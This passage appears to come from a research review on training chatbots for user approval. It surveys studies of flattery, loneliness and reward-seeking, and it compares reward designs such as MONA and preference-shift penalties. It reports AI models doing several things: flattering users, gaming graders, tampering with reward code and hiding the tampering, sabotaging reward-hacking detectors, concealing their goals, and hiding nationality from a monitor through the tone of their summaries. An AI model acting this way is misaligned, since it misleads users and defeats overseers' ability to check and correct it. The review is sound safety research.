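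The comparisons between voice and text are less reliable than the random assignment suggests, for a similar reason. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after an adjustment for time spent. However, the expressive voice itself led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. At six minutes a day, for example, the adjustment compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users.

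On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they can't rule out holidays or the season as the cause of either change.

Averages may also hide the effects on the people most at risk. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed over 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones.

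There is also evidence that companion chatbots help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, and on most days they were less lonely than a control group. This is good evidence of short-term relief but weaker evidence of lasting benefit, since loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, perhaps because people found the daily check-ins caring. The analysis also left out anyone who missed a day.

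Longer experiments have found neither large benefits nor large harms. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 had a single conversation (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). The month of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health. In a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots had similar emotional effects.

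### Can flattery go too far?

People publicly mocked the flattering GPT-4o update, which suggests that rewarding approval can discourage flattery, but users in OpenAI's own test had preferred that version. Both reactions make sense if people like flattery only in small amounts.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues found this pattern for warmth. They made a chatbot friendlier or colder in measured steps by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, a technique called steering. The friendliest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and shared personal stories. People liked moderately friendly versions best.

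A chatbot trained on these ratings would therefore stop short of the extreme. But the moderate versions also produced the most attachment, which the researchers measured partly by how sad people felt when conversations ended. Users' dislike of obvious excess doesn't remove the incentive for moderate flattery.

People's ratings better reflect how much a chatbot helped them when they answer narrower questions. A thumbs-up combines judgments of how engaging, supportive and helpful a chatbot is. Participants rated friendly chatbots as more engaging than cold ones, but no more helpful. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for making them feel understood and valued, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

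### When do immediate and later judgment part?

People can revise their approval of an answer only if they find out what happened as a result and connect that outcome to the answer. Customers did so in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues. The same happened in the Claude conversations for some kinds of harm. Some users sent a message Claude had written, for example to a partner or relative, and then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. These conversations had far fewer thumbs-up than average. The method partly explains this, since the researchers used expressions of regret to identify such cases.

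When the harm is a false belief, users may rate a conversation the same a month later as they did at the time, because they may still hold the belief. Conversations in which users had visibly adopted a distorted belief, such as a conspiracy theory, got more thumbs-up than average. Some of these users had gone on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators, and most still expressed belief rather than regret.

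People's opinions of a chatbot can also change with repeated use. In the trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, people rated friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones at the first session, on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings from a first conversation therefore overstate how much people will like this style later. Yet over the same month people grew sadder about parting from the chatbot, and the friendly versions increased their intention to seek AI companionship. Using later ratings would reduce the reward for this kind of friendliness, but counting return visits might still increase it.

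People preferred flattery for longer in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, where those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated their conversations as more helpful than the neutral group did through all 12 sessions. They also became less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale, although they spent as much time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. If the difference is real, the participants could not have noticed it, because none of them knew how satisfied they would have been with the other chatbot.

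## Does training for approval give a model lasting harmful goals?

People often approve of flattery, so training on their approval can teach a model to flatter. How dangerous this is depends on what else the model learns. It may flatter only in situations like those in training, or it may flatter on new tasks too. It may also become reward-seeking, meaning that on every task it aims for whatever it believes will be rewarded.

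Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks for its comments on essays, and users click more often when it praises weak ones.

| What the chatbot learned | Weak essay | Faulty computer code | After it learns that raters now reward criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow habit | Praises it | Points out the fault | Still praises essays |
| A habit that spread | Praises it | Calls it excellent | Still praises both |
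| Reward-seeking | Praises it | Does what it thinks the rater will like | Criticises both |

A developer couldn't tell these chatbots apart by looking only at their essays. Better ratings on essays would correct a narrow habit, but reward-seeking is harder to remove. The chatbot gives good answers wherever it expects to be checked, so training has nothing to correct.

Reward-seeking is also different from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a boat in a video game that learned to spin in circles because this earned points. The boat was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. A model can also be reward-seeking without reward hacking, for example if it considers cheating on a coding test but solves the problem properly because it decides that a grader would probably notice.

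### Would a capable model aim at approval itself?

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra argues that training for approval would probably give a model lasting harmful goals. Cotra imagines a company that trains a very capable model on human feedback across many kinds of task. Raters sometimes make mistakes, so a model that gives them what they want gets more reward than one that is always honest. For example, if raters prefer a false answer in 5 cases out of 100, an honest model is rewarded in 95 cases and a model that predicts what raters prefer is rewarded in all 100. Penalising the lies that raters catch doesn't remove this advantage, because it comes from the lies they miss.

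Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game". The model would seem helpful as long as people controlled its reward. If it could later take over that control, the same aim would give it a reason to do so.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and does not automatically become the model's goal. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an example, based on Turner's essay, of an AI that has learned to grab trash whenever it detects some in the centre of its view. Training strengthened this response because it earned reward, but nothing in the response refers to reward. Similarly, a chatbot could open every reply with a compliment without knowing that users rate its replies.

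The two arguments are compatible, because Turner's concerns what follows from reward alone and Cotra's concerns a model that understands how people train it. Training can strengthen the thought "what would the rater like?" only if the model sometimes has that thought and acts on it. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often capable models think about their raters, and whether doing so gets more reward than simpler habits.

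Some models now write about their graders, the automated processes that score their work, in their reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of these versions wrote about graders in 30–32% of their attempts. In one attempt, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained data about a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model deliberately ignored the user's request. The researchers picked this example because it was striking. Written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to why a model acts. The therapy chatbots, for example, justified whatever had earned reward.

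### From flattery to changing the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns minor ways of gaming its reward goes on to more serious ones. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In an early task, it earned reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could earn reward by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Finally, they gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had never seen in training, and checked whether it would change the code.

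The fully trained model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts (about 0.14%). In 7 of these, it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model that hadn't trained on the series never changed its reward in 100,000 attempts. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

This experiment shows that gaming can spread to a task that training never rewarded. But the rate was very low, and the researchers had designed the tasks to lead from flattery to tampering. The model had also practised altering a checklist, which is much closer to changing a reward than flattery is. So the experiment is only weak evidence that flattery alone would lead a model to tamper with its reward.

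Anthropic's paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reported much more frequent misbehaviour. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that arises from narrow training. The researchers first taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as making a program exit early so that its tests appeared to pass. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's training where such cheats worked.

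The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real goals about half the time.

RLHF only partly removed the bad behaviour. The model behaved well in ordinary chats, which resembled the RLHF prompts, but still misbehaved on tasks with tools. In this experiment, the original problem came from rewards for passing tests, and RLHF made it harder to notice. More varied RLHF prompts worked better.

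Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that a model trained on shortcuts learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and then tries to satisfy the evaluator elsewhere. But sabotaging a detector doesn't obviously earn reward, so the model may instead have learned something like "I am the kind of system that cheats". That would be a habit that spread rather than a goal of getting reward.

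### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A researcher can test whether a model is reward-seeking by changing what it has learned about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark and colleagues did this by training copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides. One copy might be trained on documents in which graders reward double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and another copy on documents in which the reverse is true. If each copy uses the marks that graders supposedly reward, the model is following graders' preferences rather than users'.

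The researchers used training documents because a model might recognise a statement in the prompt as a test. In one such case, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The documents also need to describe two opposing preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models assumed that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a coding style, and concluded that the leadership wanted it too.

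To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied the method to versions of o3 from different stages of training, which rewarded capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks and three features of coding style. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership.

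A more worrying test asked whether a model would break an explicit promise of honesty in order to finish a task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing, rather than honesty, multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the earlier version and 68 in the later one. The later version broke the promise about as often before it trained on any documents as it did with this belief, so the main effect came from convincing it that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty then depended on a belief that could easily be wrong or could change.

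The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Switching the grader's preference changed this version's behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. This fits Anthropic's finding that when training rewards a model for reward hacking, it can change more than the rewarded behaviour.

These results don't show why a model follows its grader. Approval may be the model's final goal, or it may be a means of avoiding further training that would change some other goal. The invented documents may also have favoured one party in ways the researchers didn't notice.

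Reinforcement learning may not make every model seek reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, but didn't find the effect. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning to show the effect.

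### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

To see why, suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts early in training, divided equally among its tasks. At first, it uses a trick specific to the task in 10% of attempts and thinks about the grader in 1%, and both always earn reward.

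| Number of tasks | Rewards for each task's own trick | Rewards for thinking about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

Training reinforces each trick only on its own task, but it reinforces thinking about the grader on every task. If the model thought about the grader a tenth as often, the two would be reinforced equally at 100 tasks instead of 10. *Physics of RL* likewise finds, in a toy model of the same question, that enough variety can make up for a low starting rate of reward-seeking.

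But variety in training favours any strategy that works in many settings, not just reward-seeking. As a comment on *Physics of RL* points out, arithmetic is widely useful and isn't reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, and training favours reward-seeking over it only where the two earn different rewards.

It is unclear what this means for approval signals. People rate chatbot answers on topics from recipes to breakups, so the training is varied. But praise earns approval on most of these topics, so the general strategy that training strengthens might be flattery, which doesn't require predicting what a particular rater likes. Such predictions would have a larger advantage if people differed a lot in what they liked.

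Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training might favour, and that none of them is certain to arise. For example, if training rewarded return visits, a chatbot that wanted people to keep using it could score as well as one that wanted reward.

### Which results are about approval?

Most of this evidence comes from rewards that have nothing to do with whether people liked an answer.

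| Experiment | What earned reward | What happened beyond the trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Ratings from simulated users | Some models became more sycophantic or toxic on public tests, and others didn't |
| Denison and colleagues, 2024 | Agreeing with users' politics, then other kinds of gaming | Rare tampering with the reward |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025 | Passing tests on coding tasks | Sabotage and reasoning about hidden goals |
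| Højmark and colleagues, 2026 | Performance in capabilities training | More siding with the grader |

Only Williams and colleagues rewarded approval throughout, and their results look more like narrow habits than a general aim. The model that lied about bookings scored the same as before on general tests. Their therapy chatbot targeted gameable users, which resembles reward-seeking, but it also did this when the only cue identifying them was a red or blue object. An object's color gives no reason to expect someone to reward bad advice, so the chatbot must have learned the connection from feedback.

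These experiments don't rule out that training for approval can produce reward-seeking, because each model was small and trained on one kind of conversation. If varied training matters as much as the theory predicts, these models were unlikely to become reward-seekers. Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking can depend on context. For example, a model might follow simple rules for satisfying users in a chat but reason about graders when it writes code. They suggest that a chatbot trained with RLHF may be most aware of reward in conversations, but they tested only coding. Their method would also work for approval if the invented documents described what chat raters reward.

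### How a habit becomes entrenched

A habit can last without becoming a goal. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model tries first can determine what it ends up learning. If flattery earns reward early, the model uses it more and has fewer chances to discover that a tactful correction would have earned as much.

Developers also train models on their own replies, which can strengthen a habit even when nobody rates the replies. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 70% of the time. The developer samples three replies, keeps the majority view and trains the model to match it. The rate rises to 78% after one round, 88% after two and 96% after three. If the model had started at 30%, the rate would have fallen to 22%, 12% and then 4%. The procedure makes the model more consistent, whether or not its usual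 answer is right.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods of this general kind, which they call consistency training. Some methods had the model choose or revise its own replies, and others trained it to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue in the prompt. They applied the methods to open models that they had trained to misbehave. For example, they made some models sycophantic by training them on maths problems where the user was always right, after which the models also confirmed wrong answers.

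| Behaviour before consistency training | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

One method, which trains a model's internal activity to be the same with and without the cue, reduced reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19. Other researchers had used this method to reduce sycophancy, but they started with models that usually answered honestly without the cue. Here the models were already sycophantic, so the method gave them more bad examples to copy.

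Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is a stable habit. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because when they trained models on a single reply to each prompt, without any scoring or choosing, reward hacking still fell but sycophancy didn't rise. Scoring or revising the replies therefore seems to matter for sycophancy, even though higher-scoring replies were mostly no more misaligned than others.

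Most of the methods used no approval signal, but one comparison used something close to it, a public reward model that picked the replies to train on. Sycophancy again rose and reward hacking fell. A company that repeatedly trains a chatbot on its own highest-rated replies could therefore entrench flattery while other problems improve.

Two results limit this concern. Sycophancy stayed about the same on average in Llama 3.1 models that had already been through RLHF, but rose by about 20 points in the versions that hadn't. The earlier preference training seems to have protected these models, perhaps by teaching them to correct mistakes. The pattern also changed in the largest models, where reward hacking increased, but Africa and Mani ran too few of those tests to be sure.

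*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports something similar for other shortcuts, such as exaggerating how sure an answer is or behaving safely only in what looks like a test. Some of these spread during further training or became harder to remove. The models' ordinary scores sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer watching only those scores wouldn't have noticed the shortcuts.

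### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

One remedy, inoculation prompting, keeps the flawed reward but changes the instructions. The developer explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and removes the request afterwards. If the training prompt is "write code that passes only this test", the model can learn to cheat when asked, which reduces the pressure to learn to cheat in general.

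Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a small model on programming solutions that all cheated. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model later wrote more correct programs than before training, apparently because it learned how to write code from the examples without adopting the cheating. When the examples contained no bad behaviour, the method did not significantly reduce performance on the intended tasks.

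Sycophancy was harder to prevent. A small model trained on maths conversations in which the user was always right learned to confirm wrong answers too. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Asking the model during training to praise the user made it praise users less afterwards, but mostly didn't stop it from agreeing with their mistakes. So the request has to match the unwanted behaviour closely.

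Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that most strongly produces the bad behaviour in the model before training. This was a moderate to good guide in four of five cases. It failed in the fifth because the model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions.

MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that inoculation can also work with reinforcement learning. When they told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it still cheated in almost every attempt, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. What a model learns from cheating therefore depends partly on whether it had permission. Højmark and colleagues call inoculation only a partial remedy, and cite later work in which it still led to unwanted behaviour.

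For a chatbot trained on approval, the developer could add an instruction such as "say whatever will get a thumbs-up, even if it isn't true". But developers can't easily write a precise instruction for a behavior they haven't noticed, such as leaving out a risk. A general instruction like the one above also asks the model to think about its raters, which could give it practice in reward-seeking. Wichers and colleagues didn't test the method with approval rewards, so it is unclear how serious this problem would be.

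### Could a desire for approval be a good thing?

People want approval too, and most aren't ruthless manipulators. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes (2025) argues that an innate drive for approval explains much of human decency. According to this theory, the brain produces a reward when someone we like or admire seems pleased with us, and a fainter one when we imagine they would be. Byrnes guesses that some people may think about how others see them 10,000 times a day.

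The drive is useful because it responds to imagined approval. Someone who finds a wallet on an empty street may feel proud of returning it even if nobody will ever know, because they can picture a friend's reaction. Byrnes thinks this makes people more inclined to follow norms when nobody is watching, though the effect may be small and may fade as they learn they can get away with breaking them.

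Byrnes contrasts this human drive with secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, and expects the robot would end up wanting people to notice it following them. An approval signal for a chatbot seems closer to the button than to the human drive, since it depends on what the rater saw. If so, the danger comes less from wanting approval than from rewarding undetected deception the same as honesty.

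Even the human version of the drive has faults. Powerful people often surround themselves with flatterers. Byrnes thinks this happens because leaders enjoy the praise and their followers want to impress someone important. People can also escape disapproval by avoiding their critics or persuading themselves that the critics don't matter. An AI system with the same drive might learn to prefer users who are easy to please.

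Byrnes therefore has strong doubts about relying on such a drive in advanced AI. Nobody knows how to build it, and an AI system wouldn't grow up at human speed among people who could see through it. Today's language models show some of the same behaviour because they learned from human writing, but researchers disagree about whether that will last as models become more capable. The theory is also speculative about people, since it relies on groups of brain cells that nobody has yet identified.

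## Can the reward be redesigned so that manipulation does not pay?

A developer can change what earns reward without first finding out whether a model is pursuing reward. Some changes target a single fault. For example, a penalty can target agreement with false beliefs, and hindsight feedback can target false claims about products. More general designs try to remove the reward for influencing people, or take the reward from a source that is harder to influence. Researchers have tested most of these approaches only in simulations and small tasks, though one large experiment changed real social media feeds.

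### Removing the gain from influence

A chatbot's reply can raise its later ratings by more than one route:

- reply → the user's problem gets solved → higher ratings
- reply → the user becomes dependent → higher ratings

A path-specific objective rewards a system for approval or engagement it gains by solving the user's problem, but not for what it gains by making the user dependent. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, designed it for "delicate states", which are parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, that are hard to write a reward for and that deliberate influence can easily damage. The developer only has to decide that the system shouldn't gain by changing those beliefs, not which beliefs are good.

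To calculate the reward, the developer picks a default reply and estimates how dependent the user would be after it. Every candidate reply then gets the score it would earn if the user were in that state:

score = E[U with X replaced by X_d]

Here U is the total reward, X is the user's dependence, and X_d is the dependence that the default reply d would have produced. The definition of a control incentive used the same expression to detect a gain from influence, and this design uses it as the reward.

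In the earlier two-turn example, making candour the default cuts flattery's second-turn reward from 0.9 to 0.6, so flattery's total falls to 1.1, below candour's 1.2.

The result depends on which paths the developer cuts. In that example, overclaiming earned 0.7 in the first turn but only 0.4 in the second, because the user discovered the mistake and lost trust. If the developer treats trust as delicate too, the second turn counts as 0.6, and overclaiming earns the highest total reward, 1.3. Cutting the path through trust makes sense because a chatbot could manipulate that trust, but the risk of losing it is also part of the chatbot's incentive to be honest.

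Cutting a causal path removes the system's incentive to influence people, but the system can still benefit if they change for other reasons. In a toy example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent can reach an ice cream by a long route worth 1 or a short route worth 10, but a person is standing on the short one. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person into a river. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate, the agent takes the long route, but it still takes the short one if the person falls in by accident. A chatbot trained this way would have no reason to make people dependent, but could still take advantage of users who already were.

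They also tried the method on the simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, in which selection among many recommenders had made users' interests change faster. They marked interests as delicate and chose which recommenders to copy based on the clicks each would have got if interests had followed a default course. They tested three defaults: users' starting interests, the interests users would have developed with random articles, and a simple rule in which interest in favourite topics grows slightly. All three slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, with about the same accuracy and less than 15% more training time.

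None of them stopped the drift. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. The method therefore protects people only when the side effects of ordinary good service are mostly harmless, which is hard to prove. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' proposed fix, did worse in the long run. It slowed learning at first, but the recommenders then became more accurate and changed users' interests more.

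Loyalty, meaning how often users came back, remained a legitimate target in the simulation, on the reasoning that good service earns it. But a companion app can also increase loyalty by making people lonely, and a developer who copied this choice would still reward the app for doing that.

The score is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe a user who has read one reply but is in the state that a different reply would have produced. Beyond a single step, experiments can't determine the score without further assumptions, so a developer needs a simulation of users. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that psychological states are hard to observe and that deciding which of them are delicate is an ethical choice.

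### Penalising changes in preferences

A developer could instead penalize the system for shifting people's preferences too far from what they would otherwise have been. Carroll and colleagues tested this in their 2022 paper on preference shifts. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences. They compared the predictions with "safe shifts", changes they were willing to trust.

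The new reward added three scores with equal weight: engagement as usual, the value of the same items judged by the user's starting tastes, and their value judged by the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender that gives people a new taste and then satisfies it does well on engagement but badly on the other two.

The users were simulated, and some tastes made their choices more predictable, which gave the recommender a reason to push people towards them.

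| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call a slight loss. A company would probably disagree, although engagement was only 8% below the short-term recommender's. The penalised recommender's higher total is weak evidence of success, because it was trained on that total. Its users' tastes also stayed visibly closer to both baselines, which is better evidence.

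These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained recommenders on the learned model of users instead, the penalty still worked, but the model overestimated the total for the recommender without the penalty, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying on such a model would have ranked the two systems correctly but underestimated how much the worse one changed people.

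Whoever sets the baseline decides which changes count as harmful. A user's starting tastes are easy to record, but using them as the baseline penalises a feed for helping someone discover gardening. Random recommendations allow for some change, but they are drawn from the platform's own catalogue, so if half the posts are angry, about half of a random feed will be too. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent, since a random reply would be useless. A developer might have to use a plain, neutral chatbot as the baseline, or no chatbot at all.

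The company would normally choose the baseline, and it has a commercial reason to pick one close to what its system already does. Users could set their own by saying in advance how they want to change, or a regulator could require companies to report shifts against a common baseline. Both options would make the choice more legitimate, but errors in the model of users would remain.

### Shortening the horizon

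A system that gets no credit for later rewards has no reason to manipulate people to obtain them. It also has no reason to do useful work that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, bring back foresight through an overseer, a person or model that judges how useful each action is likely to be. The name is short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The two kinds of training maximise different things:

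ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be

A system trained with MONA can still follow long plans, as long as each step looks sensible to the overseer. The overseer's forecast must not depend on what happens after the action, or the system could earn approval by corrupting the result.

In one test, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that were easy to pass. This version earned more reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

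In another test, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made decisions from its own summaries. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to use that tone when it decided. An AI monitor read every summary and imposed almost no penalties. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality. By accident, the researchers also ran a version that rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still hid nationality in the tone, so the monitor's penalty can't be the main reason it did this.

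The third test was a small grid game where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the original perfect approval with approval learned from examples. Two classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to honest play or to cheating, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates.

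| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval mostly failed at the task, so its lack of cheating is weak evidence of safety. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath attributes the failures to too little optimisation, and longer training could improve the agent's play or bring the cheating back.

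#### Why flattery survives

If each chatbot reply counts as one step, MONA doesn't reward the system for making users dependent so that they rate later replies more highly. Flattery that pleases someone immediately still earns reward, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy. The system also still has an incentive to influence the overseer, for example by making an action look more useful than it is.

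In the numerical example, overclaiming earns 0.1 more reward than candour on the first turn. An overseer who realised that the chatbot was guessing could subtract 0.2 from the reward for overclaiming to account for lost trust, and candour would then earn more. An overseer who believed the guess would have no reason to make that deduction, so overclaiming would still earn more.

Standard RLHF already rates single replies, so for many chatbots MONA would change little except that raters would also make a forecast. It would matter more to a company that trains on whole conversations or long agent tasks.

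MONA also conflicts with hindsight feedback, which shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge. Seeing the outcome helps a rater catch a false claim in a single reply, but it makes approval depend on results that the system may have learned to corrupt. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval for each summary in the loan task on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made, the trained model learned to pass nationality to that copy through the summary's tone. Hindsight seems the better choice for a shopping chatbot, where false claims in single replies are the known problem, but forecasts are safer for an agent that can alter its own tests.

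The drawback of MONA is that a system can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which expert players first took for a mistake. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. That advice may not hold for later, more capable models.

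### Changing whose judgment counts

A developer can also keep the training method but replace the user's immediate reaction with another judgment, such as the user's considered opinion, agreement between different groups, or a verdict based on written principles.

#### Considered ratings

Platforms can ask people in surveys whether they want more of what they saw, or whether a conversation helped them. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by such answers, the feed became less angry but potentially more one-sided. Few people answer surveys, so platforms need to learn more from each answer. Milli and colleagues describe one method that counts clicks only to the extent that they match what users say they value. Another method infers people's deeper preferences from when they return to the platform, which brings back the problem that people also return out of habit.

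Ratings that people give after reflection offer less protection against slow influence, because a person whose standards have changed will answer the survey by the new standards. These ratings also cost more to collect than clicks. *Position* points out that usage-based pricing and retention targets favour quick, smooth conversations, while companies rarely measure long-term outcomes, which are hard to turn into frequent training signals.

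#### Agreement across groups

Bridging methods favour content that people on different sides approve of. Suppose 90% of one group and 20% of another like a partisan answer, while 50% of each like a balanced one. The partisan answer has higher average approval, 55% to 50%. If the reward is instead the lower of the two groups' approval ratings, the balanced answer wins, 50% to 20%. Bridging therefore discourages flattering one side, but it doesn't discourage flattery that everyone likes. A compliment that 80% of each group enjoy would beat both answers under either rule.

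Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this idea and four other rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five rankings or to their usual feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. The ranking closest to cross-group approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging.

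Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. The cross-group ranking had no statistically significant effect by itself, although it started late because of technical delays. The clearest reductions came from adding reliable news and from promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones.

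The rankings had little commercial cost. Across all five, people spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Only the cross-group ranking reduced use on X. Although hostility fell, people reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with the rankings that added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

The experiment changed feeds only on desktop computers, and Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because writers would adapt to it. Writers might become more constructive, or they might learn to write posts that the language model wrongly classifies as common ground. The experiment couldn't test which would happen, because nobody was writing posts to rank higher under the model. In a private chat, only one person reads the reply, so the developer would need a panel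 of outside raters or a prediction of what they would think.

#### Written principles

An AI judge can compare replies against written principles, such as "choose the reply that is more honest", and developers can train the reward model on its verdicts. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known example, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest similar judges as a source of approval for MONA. With an AI judge, pleasing the user no longer raises the reward directly, and the same standard can be applied to millions of replies.

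The judge may still favour what users like. The Anthropic reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested did little to discourage disempowering replies, although they did not compare feedback based on principles with feedback from users. They suggest rewarding empowerment explicitly, which would at least add the missing value to the reward. That reward would also be a proxy, and a judge might mistake a refusal to give advice for respect for the user's independence.

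A trained model can also game the judge, as the maths model that impersonated reviewers did. The loan model did so more subtly, by writing summaries in which the monitor detected no violation. Combining several different judges would make both tricks harder, but judges built from similar models may miss the same things.

The principles can also be flawed, as with the supportiveness rubric that penalised replies for challenging the user. A company that writes "be supportive" into its principles could end up with much of the flattery that training on thumbs-up clicks would have produced.

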